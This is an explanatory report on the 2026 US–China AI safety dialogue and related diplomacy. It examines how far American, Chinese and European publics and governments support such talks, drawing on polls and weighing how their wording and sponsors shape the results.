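# Public and government support for AI safety talks between the United States, China and Europe

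## What AI safety talks are and what it means to be open to them

An AI safety dialogue is a series of talks between states, or between people from those states, about preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harm can come from deliberate misuse, accidents, or people losing control of a system. Most of the discussion is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

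The United States and China agreed to set up such a dialogue in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI, not necessarily machines that surpass humans. The two governments also agreed on an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

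They agreed to all this while quarrelling over AI. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, Washington accused Chinese companies in the weeks before the visit of "distilling" American models, that is, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing answered that Washington was running a "Cold War playbook". On 4 December, after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still called American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad, a "technological iron curtain" (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026).

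### What the talks cover

Misuse is the easiest subject to explain, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have these tools. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, made the case in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He pointed out that frontier models had already found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon. A criminal can use a model from either country against targets in the other, so a government that secures only its own companies' models is still exposed to misuse of the other country's models. The same problem arises in biology, where a model might help someone make a weapon.

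An accident is harm that nobody intended. Between rival states, the affected government may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. The incident channel is meant for such cases, but it has only been agreed and is not yet operating. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no start date, and that nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

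Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer stop or correct. The American and Chinese governments both mention it. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for joint work to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). KPBS found, however, that American participants tend to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while the Chinese side thinks more about the stability of its political system and about making its own hardware.

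The last subject is AI in military decisions. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The worry is that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone fixes in advance which decisions stay with people, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the same article, he complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

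If the talks get that far, much of the work would concern testing. Singer compares this to crash-testing cars, but the comparison is imperfect because AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardized, and a model changes after release as developers update it and users discover new things it can do. He would have the two sides compare how they organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models. Bessent's plans are similar. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026),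 wants the dialogue to take up what developers must do before they release a system, which is a more demanding subject because the two sides would move from comparing methods to setting duties.

### How they differ from trade talks, arms control and treaties

Trade negotiators swap concessions that both sides can count, but in AI safety talks it is hard to say which side has made a concession to the other. In trade, the American and Chinese governments have been discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss market access and regulations for farm products, as the Argentine newspaper Ámbito reported in *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. In safety talks, if an American test method helps a Chinese laboratory catch a dangerous flaw, Americans are safer too.

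In practice, the trade talks and the AI talks overlap. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the economic negotiations, also chaired the AI exchange of September 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though officials of the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. Because of this overlap, a collapse over tariffs might also end the AI talks, or regular trade meetings might keep the AI talks going when they would otherwise lapse.

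Arms control limits weapons and usually includes some way to check that each side obeys. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI covers a similar subject but includes no such checks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. The two countries' armed forces also have their own channels. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These meetings are military diplomacy, and progress in them is poor evidence of progress on AI.

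A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Nothing that Washington and Beijing agreed about AI in 2026 is a treaty, and VOA noted that the Shenzhen understanding did not appear in any written statement. After a meeting, governments usually publish their own summaries, called readouts, which can differ. After the September summit, the White House wrote of a dialogue on "SI" whose next exchange would come "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI" and "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. These differences are small, but a reader who saw only one version would not know which words both sides had accepted.

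### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials attending in a private capacity. In the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, for example, which the University of California started in 1993, officials from foreign and defence ministries meet with academics and can try out ideas without binding anyone. Track 2 talks include no serving officials. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS that she had joined several such discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, and that people there spoke more candidly because they did not need to reach a public consensus.

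Ideas do travel between official and Track 2 talks. China broke off direct military talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the senior China official on the American National Security Council at the time, told KPBS that the Americans floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level and topics of renewed military contacts, then took the results into formal channels and negotiated there. Even so, a lively Track 2 meeting proves only that some experts are willing to talk, not that their governments are.

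### Four levels of openness

Calling a country "open" to AI safety talks can mean very different things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another. It helps to separate four levels of openness, though these are a working distinction for sorting evidence and not an established scale in political science.

- Approval: a person thinks that the talks are a good idea. Surveys measure this, and saying yes costs the respondent nothing.
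- Declaration: a government, company or public figure says so in public, or announces a shared aim.
- Participation: they send people to the talks, with an agenda and some authority to discuss it.
- Costly commitment: they give something up, for example by sharing test results, accepting checks or limiting a system.

Support does not always move through these levels in order. A government can take part in talks without its voters having heard of them, and the public can approve of talks that no government offers. An agreement can also move from one level to another. The incident channel is now a declaration, and it will become participation once each side has someone to answer the line. The first act to involve a sacrifice would be one government reporting an embarrassing failure of its own before the other had noticed it.

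The understanding on military AI is only a declaration until the two governments define it and find some way to check it. It is easily mistaken for a more demanding commitment because it sounds like a limit on weapons. Bessent gave no details. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout mentioned human control of AI but no specific limit on military systems.

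A voter can consistently favour talks with China and refuse to let American companies slow down for them, since an exchange of testing methods or a telephone line for emergencies requires no slowdown. Her refusal doesn't show whether she would accept other commitments, such as letting outsiders check a model. A pollster would count her as a supporter if he asked only about talks and as an opponent if he asked only about slowing down, and either answer would be accurate but incomplete.

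This voter's position is close to the official American one. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump agreed to the September dialogue but refused to put on "brakes". A government can satisfy such a voter for years by attending meetings without making any concessions.

A government that attends talks only to win relief from chip controls still counts as participating under the definitions above. Singer describes the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024 in roughly this way. He says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The levels are based on conduct because motives are mostly not visible, and requiring pure motives would disqualify almost every diplomatic delegation. But motives affect how long participation lasts, since a government that comes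 for chips has a reason to leave once it is sure of getting none. Singer supports the talks but would refuse any trade of "chips for safety".

The obvious test is what such a government does when it gets no relief, and there was a partial test in November 2026. On the 16th the American Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to advanced chips. Three days later Xi received Trump in Shenzhen and still called for closer coordination on AI risks. This might show that Beijing values the safety talks for their own sake. It might equally show that Beijing still hoped to head off further controls, which is how Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explained Xi's warmth towards Trump in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Telling the two explanations apart would require China to keep attending the talks after many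 more refusals of relief.

### The meetings so far

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, with American, Chinese and European officials present.
- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI.
- November 2024, Lima: President Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
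- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi meet, with AI on the agenda.
- September 2026, New York: Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI during economic talks.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue and the incident channel.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet for the third time that year and discuss human control of AI.

UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place.

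Europe has taken part mostly through larger gatherings such as Bletchley and through separate contacts with the United States and China. The United States and the European Union resumed a dialogue about China in Brussels after a break of more than two years, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*, but China did not take part. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI, as El Balad reported in *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A three-way summit in Shenzhen brought together the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, but there appears to be no standing forum in which the United States, China and Europe discuss AI safety.

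Disputes between Washington and Beijing can therefore interrupt the talks between them more directly than any others. The next strain is due on 10 January 2027, when their trade truce expires, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times. Their dispute over chips shows no sign of ending. It is unclear whether the current willingness of publics and governments to support the talks can sustain them through such disputes.

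## What Americans think of cooperating with China on AI

Many polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI or about China, but few asked about the two together. The survey closest to the subject of the talks was conducted by YouGov, an online polling company, between 10 and 14 September, shortly before Xi came to Washington. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works against nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with their communications. Yu Donghui of the China Review News Agency reported in *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* (2026) that 79% said working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism was in the interest of American national security. Asked to choose between working with China on AI risks and winning the AI race as fast as possible, 85% chose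 working with China.

Neither figure exactly measures support for AI safety talks. The 79% comes from a question about three dangers at once, so a voter who remembers Cold War arms control and has no opinion about AI could easily say yes. The 85% comes from a question about AI alone, but its meaning depends heavily on the alternative respondents were offered, which Yu describes in two slightly different ways. In the first, respondents chose between cooperating and winning the race as soon as possible. In the second, one option was to manage AI risks responsibly and cooperate with China, and the other was to put the fastest possible progress first. If the second version is closer to what respondents saw, a voter who wanted strict American rules and did not care about China would still have picked the cooperative answer, because it was the only one that included safety.

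NTI's headline for the result was that 85% of registered voters "support the United States working with China to mitigate AI risks". The headline left out that the poll had offered voters only one other choice, a race, so it presented a preference between two options as plain support for one of them.

According to Yu, 82% of voters supported shared American and Chinese safety rules to make it harder to create or modify dangerous pathogens with new technologies, and 83% supported engaging China to prevent a nuclear arms race. Only 34% said that the United States should treat China as a rival in developing AI. The pathogen proposal goes furthest because shared rules, unlike talks, would bind both countries. But voters were not told what the rules would cost an American laboratory.

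### Approving of cooperation and paying for it

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The poll asked about each aim separately, so respondents could call both important. Many must have done so, but the figures don't show which aim they would give up if they could not have both.

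In a Gallup survey, 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security. These answers are compatible as long as the rules don't hurt the country's position in the AI race, and politicians disagree about whether they do.

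In September, Politico's pollsters asked a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick an answer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. These answers may be partly inconsistent, since people agree with alarming statements more readily than they act on them. But a voter could reasonably give both answers if she thinks China would still build the dangerous system if America slowed down alone. She might judge a slowdown that both countries accepted differently, but Politico's question, as Goddard reported it, did not cover that.

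Other pollsters have found voters more willing to risk losing the lead in AI for the sake of safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority of registered voters surveyed by his firm, Change Research, in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to keep ahead of countries like China. But its next relevant poll, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), found voters almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act on its own.

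| Poll | Dates and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for careful development |
| Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules at the possible price of the AI lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
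| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51% to 49% for coordination |
| China Review News Agency on the YouGov poll | 10–14 September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Work with China on AI risks, or win the race as fast as possible | 85% for working with China |
| Goddard on the Politico poll | September 2026 | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind, or not | Split |

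Fox News found 51% support for coordinating with "other countries", while YouGov found 85% support for cooperating with China. This is surprising, because "other countries" include Britain and Japan. The likeliest explanation is that the two polls offered different alternatives. Fox News's alternative was to "act independently", a respectable position with a long tradition among American voters. YouGov's was to win a race as fast as possible, which sounds reckless. The order of YouGov's questions may also have mattered. Yu does not give it, but 81% of the same respondents said they were worried that AI could cause a nuclear or biological disaster, and a question like that would make people more cautious if it came first.

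The trade-off respondents faced differed from poll to poll. In the December Fox News poll, choosing caution meant giving up speed. In Politico's, it meant possibly falling behind, which is worse. In the May Fox News poll, choosing coordination meant giving up some freedom to decide alone, which about half of voters seem reluctant to do. Across these polls, American support for AI safety is broad and fairly steady, but there is much less certain support for pursuing it with other countries, which the talks with China depend on.

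These polls show which aim people rank higher when forced to choose, but the answers had no consequences for respondents' jobs or the country's military strength. The questions also almost always describe the harm as hypothetical, saying that the United States "might" fall behind or "could" lose its lead. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (2026), 62% of Americans said that their own lives would not get worse if China gained more power than the United States, although respondents generally viewed such a change as a bad thing. The paper used this result to question whether the public would make large sacrifices to stay ahead. If that doubt is right, so many voters may accept the risk of losing the AI lead when a pollster mentions it partly because they do not expect to suffer much without the lead, even though they would rather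 keep it.

### Chance and wording

The size of the sample matters less here than readers of polls tend to assume. Suppose that YouGov had drawn its 1,000 voters at random. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 79% of 1,000 gives

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0129, or 1.29 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives a margin of about 2.5 points. The share among all registered voters would then be between roughly 76.5% and 81.5%.

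The true margin is somewhat wider. YouGov recruits people who have volunteered to take surveys, then weights their answers so that respondents from underrepresented groups count for more. This makes the sample resemble the electorate but adds noise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported a margin of 3.7 points for its January poll, which also used 1,000 registered voters from YouGov. A random sample of that size would have a margin of at most 3.1 points, so weighting raised it by about a fifth. If weighting had a similar effect in the September poll, the margin for the 79% would be 3 points.

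The 85% in the YouGov poll is 34 points higher than the 51% in the Fox News poll of May. For two random samples of about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but hardly by a third of the electorate. Most of the gap must come from differences in the polls' questions.

America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, asked voters twice in the same survey whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that put limits on its development. Before asking the second time, the pollsters raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

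Naming China without describing a threat seems to have a smaller effect. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, 76% prioritized safety in AI over innovation, 12% prioritized innovation, and the rest were unsure. The question did not mention China. Excluding the unsure, about 14% chose innovation, compared with the 20% who chose speed when Fox News gave keeping ahead of countries like China as the reason for it. The comparison is rough because the polls were nine months apart and innovation is not the same as speed.

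A better way to measure such effects is to assign people different arguments at random. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, did this in a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted in June 2018. They published it in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. One group read an argument that America needed to lead in AI to protect its security. A second read about the dangers of an arms race, and a third read an appeal to the common humanity of Americans and Chinese. A control group read no such argument. Everyone then gave an opinion on two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant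 giving up some American advantages.

On average, respondents agreed with both cooperation and competition. Zhang and Dafoe had not made them choose, so the answers were not contradictory, but it is hard to see a government pursuing both fully. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and most respondents probably had little idea what an AI arms race would involve. It still helps in interpreting the 2026 polls, because it shows that high support for cooperation does not imply low support for competition. Swartz reports that Change Research found the same in March 2025, when a majority favoured stricter rules at home and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Politicians can therefore honestly cite public opinion in favour of either talks or the race.

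The 2018 statement about cooperation was also more demanding than most later ones, because agreeing with it meant accepting the loss of some American advantages. YouGov's 2026 question on the national interest apparently mentioned no drawback.

### Party and age

Republicans and Democrats differ little on AI safety but more on working with other countries. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety first. Gallup found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favored keeping rules on safety and data security. Yu reports that about three-quarters of Republicans and a clearly larger share of Democrats supported cooperation with China in the September YouGov poll. But when Fox News asked about coordinating with other countries, six in ten Democrats favored it, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Goddard also singles out Trump's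 voters as inclined to prioritize keeping the lead.

About half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported. The two parties disagree more about the value of staying ahead of China. In the Carnegie poll, most Republicans thought their lives would get worse if China overtook the United States, while most Democrats thought they would not. A voter who expects to be worse off would see losing the lead in AI as a real drawback.

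Republicans are also divided on China. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement considered the tariffs a success, while other Republicans sharply disagreed. The Council expected further splits over how to deal with China. This division may help the talks as long as Trump conducts them, since his followers have a reason to accept from him what they would attack in a Democrat. Testing this conjecture would take a survey that varied the president's name.

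Rocco's *Poll Finds Republicans Want Trump to Negotiate with China on AI* reports on a survey of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The headline fits the conjecture that Republicans will like the idea better as a message from their own side than from a group that wants regulation. The article also shows how a sponsor can use that preference, by stressing how well voters agree with Trump's own remarks on AI safeguards.

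In the September YouGov poll, 15% of voters aged 18 to 29 said the United States should treat China as a rival in AI, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. The subgroups are small, but the 31-point gap is too large to be noise. If YouGov had 150 voters in the youngest group and 250 in the oldest, the margin of error on the difference would be around 8 points. The generational pattern also appears in general surveys about China. Li (2026), in *Poll shows US youth favor China engagement, reject restrictive policies*, relayed a Chicago Council report that most younger Americans do not consider China a critical threat and favour friendly cooperation.

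Polls give mixed evidence on whether young Americans are more likely than older ones to support AI talks. In the Fox News poll of May, 49% of young voters were willing to coordinate with other countries, compared with 54% of the oldest voters, and 69% called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84%. With subgroups of this size, the first gap could well be chance, but the second is very unlikely to be. However, the Associated Press and NORC found more worry about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in December Fox News had found young voters keener on caution. The simplest reading is that young people think better of China than older people do, but that their view of China is a poor guide to what they want done about AI.

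### Who paid for the question

A sponsor can influence a poll without tampering with the answers, by choosing the subject, the wording and the release date, and by leaving unfavorable results out of its announcement. NTI and ReThink Media wanted more cooperation on catastrophic risks, and they published an encouraging result shortly before a summit where such cooperation was under discussion. This is ordinary advocacy, but it means the 85% is better treated as the upper end of what Americans will say when the alternative is unattractive than as a neutral estimate of support.

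Other poll sponsors have their own aims. The AI Policy Institute polls to inform policy on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 1,023 likely voters questioned on 18 June wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips "when national security requires it", while 25% wanted to maximize exports. That wording is hard to disagree with, because the dispute is about when national security requires restrictions. National Security Action, a foreign-policy advocacy group critical of Trump, found in *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (2025) that 70% of voters worried more about growing tensions that could lead to conflict than about America not standing up strongly enough to China. At least as the group presents the finding, respondents could not say that they worried about both equally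 or about neither.

One way to account for sponsors' bias is to look for results that are unwelcome to them. America's New Majority Project wrote its questions around the threat of Chinese dominance and called the Chinese government "the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). It still found that more voters favored limits on AI than maximum speed. Change Research argues that voters put safety first, but it also reports that they want to slow China down. Such findings deserve more trust than a sponsor's headline, and they are consistent with each other. Most Americans want limits on AI, even with China in mind, and most want to stay ahead of China.

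Journalists then choose which findings to report. Yu used the YouGov poll to contrast an open-minded American public with politicians who fear a Chinese lead. Li, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cited an expert who attributed young Americans' views to the failure of Washington's "containment" narrative. Both surveys are real, but a Chinese reader of these articles would probably not realize that about half of American voters prefer to act independently on AI, or that most of them want to keep China from getting high technology.

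### How Americans see China in general

Americans' general opinion of China has softened, which makes it easier for a president to meet its leader. Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026), written for the Chicago Council, reported in September that more than half of the public supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. The share of voters who call China an enemy of democracy fell by 15 points from August 2022, to 51% in May 2026 (Napolitan News Service, *Just Half Now Call China an Enemy of Democracy*, 2026). In a survey by NORC and the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, 59% of Americans wanted their government to work more closely with China's (Zhou, *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation*, 2026). The interviews took place in June 2025, shortly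 after Trump had imposed his "Liberation Day" tariffs (The Star, *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals*, 2026), so they cannot reflect the summits of 2026.

Prices may explain much of this change. In 2020 and 2021, majorities favoured cutting trade with China even if prices rose. By May 2026, after the tariffs, 62% opposed significantly reducing it, according to a poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and the research company Ipsos (*As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*, 2026). Voters who have learned that quarrels with China raise prices have a reason to want calmer relations, and they may support AI talks for that reason without having thought about AI.

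Americans who favour cooperation may not trust China any more than before. In the same poll, 37% called China a rival, 21% an adversary, one in five a necessary strategic partner, and 2% an ally. Seven in ten wanted to prohibit American companies from selling China sensitive high-tech products. Together with the AI Policy Institute's figures, this makes it fairly clear that most Americans who favour cooperation do not want to open the market for chips. That complicates the talks, because the Chinese government has used its meetings with American officials to press for such an opening, as Singer described for Geneva in 2024.

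Many Americans think the United States has already lost its lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), they were three times as likely to say that China is more advanced in AI as to say that the United States is, although many were unsure. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Support looks stronger in Gallup's 79% and in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which described the public's answer to a similar question as a "resounding yes". Part of the difference comes from how pollsters group the answers. Pew's 43% counts only the two strongest answers, while a figure for everyone who considers leadership "important" includes people who care about it only mildly. Those people are unlikely to oppose talks with China for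 fear of losing the race.

### What pollsters have not asked

None of these surveys asked about the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September or about the incident channel, and most predate both. It is therefore unknown how many Americans have heard of either, and support for talks that people know nothing about can change quickly once a politician attacks them. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a related question, about how AI would affect relations between the United States and China over ten years, and published the answers by party. Those answers are forecasts and don't measure support for talks, since someone can expect AI to damage relations and consider talks more necessary for that reason.

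The polls also leave out specific commitments that would involve sacrifice or risk. Nobody seems to have asked whether an American company should give its safety test results to a Chinese institute, whether Chinese experts should be allowed to check an American model if Americans could check a Chinese one, or whether Washington should tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure of an American system. The pollsters also didn't ask voters about a mutual slowdown. This is a serious gap because Politico's respondents split when slowing down meant falling behind, and an agreement for both countries to slow down would be meant to prevent that.

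A mutual slowdown would also raise the question of whether China would keep its word. In 2024, only 4% of voters told America's New Majority Project that they had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Support for a slowdown would probably depend on how compliance was checked, so a pollster would need to describe the checks.

In the University of Maryland's "public consultation" surveys, respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. The university's Program for Public Consultation (2025) used such a briefing in its August 2025 questionnaire on AI. According to CISSM, the university's centre for international and security studies, 74% supported an American effort to negotiate a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Republicans and Democrats hardly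 differed. Support was down from 81% in 2024 but remained high, although respondents had also read that such a ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. An earlier Maryland survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that voters favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects.

This is the best sign so far that Americans might accept real constraints, not just talks, because the respondents had heard the arguments against the proposals. However, the proposals were multilateral, so respondents did not have to imagine Chinese inspectors in American data centres, as they would with a similar agreement between the United States and China.

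It is unclear how much Americans' views on cooperating with China on AI affect their votes. NTI and ReThink Media's January poll asked a similar question about nuclear weapons and Russia. In that poll, 54% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured a deal to keep or reduce both countries' arsenals, and 41% said it would make no difference. The poll also found that 87% supported accepting a Russian offer to observe the existing limits for at least another year. Pollsters could ask equally concrete questions about the AI dialogue with China once the two governments have agreed on specific measures.

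## Public opinion in China, Europe and other countries

Pollsters outside the United States have asked many questions about AI and about how people see America and China, but almost none about talks between the two. In China, the closest question seems to be one that two researchers asked university students in 2024, about whether AI would develop safely without Chinese-American cooperation. Europeans, Indians and people in about 25 other countries have told pollsters whom they trust to regulate AI. But someone who distrusts both Washington and Beijing could want them to talk for that reason, or could think talks pointless. Most of the evidence therefore concerns attitudes that might make a public more or less receptive to AI talks, and it isn't always obvious which effect an attitude would have.

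### How Chinese people see the United States

NORC polled 1,002 adults in mainland China by telephone between 25 April and 16 June 2025 for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, the non-profit founded by former President Jimmy Carter. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China. But 61% wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with limiting American power, each when appropriate. Another 23% wanted mainly friendly cooperation, and 15% wanted mainly to limit American power (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*).

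The 61% who chose the mixed option may not all support AI talks. That option was open both to people who want the two countries to compare safety tests and to people who would refuse to compare anything until Washington sells China more chips. The 15% figure is more informative, because only these respondents chose a policy with which AI talks would seem inconsistent.

AI does not come up in the analysis. Respondents worried most about a conflict with the United States over Taiwan, which 57% called a major threat, and economic competition with the United States, at 55%. A majority also saw trade and economic ties as the most important basis of the relationship, while 27% named common security interests. The same officials run the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so Chinese opinion of the dialogue may well depend on tariffs.

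Some evidence suggests that public opinion could change quickly. On 12 May 2025, while the interviews were going on, the United States and China announced a tariff deal. The share of respondents who wanted a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% afterwards, and the share who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%.

The overall figure of 23% is midway between 18% and 28%, so about half of the interviews must have taken place before the deal. With about 500 people in each half, and allowing for the design effect of 1.77 that NORC reports, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points for the question on cooperation and 6 for the question on friendship. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise on cooperation, but it is only barely ruled out for the rise on friendship. The people who answered early may also have differed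 from those who took several calls to reach.

The Carter Center's *Center Experts Share What China Actually Thinks* argues that public opinion shapes how Beijing defines threats and sets its foreign policy. That may be true, but in May 2025 the governments acted first and opinion followed. If that is the usual order, the Chinese public is unlikely to push Beijing into AI talks or to stop it from holding them. Successful talks could build public support, which an open quarrel could destroy just as quickly.

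The improvement did not last. Chinese feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 on a 100-point scale in the second half of 2025, according to China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a report from a twice-yearly survey by the Carter Center and Emory University. The interviews with 2,506 people ended on 1 January 2026, before any of the 2026 summits. The survey also found that the Chinese public expects the United States to treat China as an equal in trade (Carter Center, *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*). Nobody has asked the same people about AI safety checks, but those who expect equal treatment in trade would probably object to checks that only Chinese companies had to undergo.

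### Chinese optimism about AI

Chinese respondents are among the most positive in the world about AI itself. More than 90% of respondents in China and Vietnam told Gallup in 2026 that AI would mostly improve daily life, as Cave reported in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. Edelman, a public relations firm, found in 2025 that 87% of respondents in mainland China trusted AI. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* reports that trust had risen 9% since November 2023.

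Other surveys give somewhat different numbers. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, cites a Stanford University report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a lower figure of 69% who saw the benefits as greater than the risks, but does not name the survey. One possible reason for such a gap is that online panels in China reach educated city dwellers more easily than villagers.

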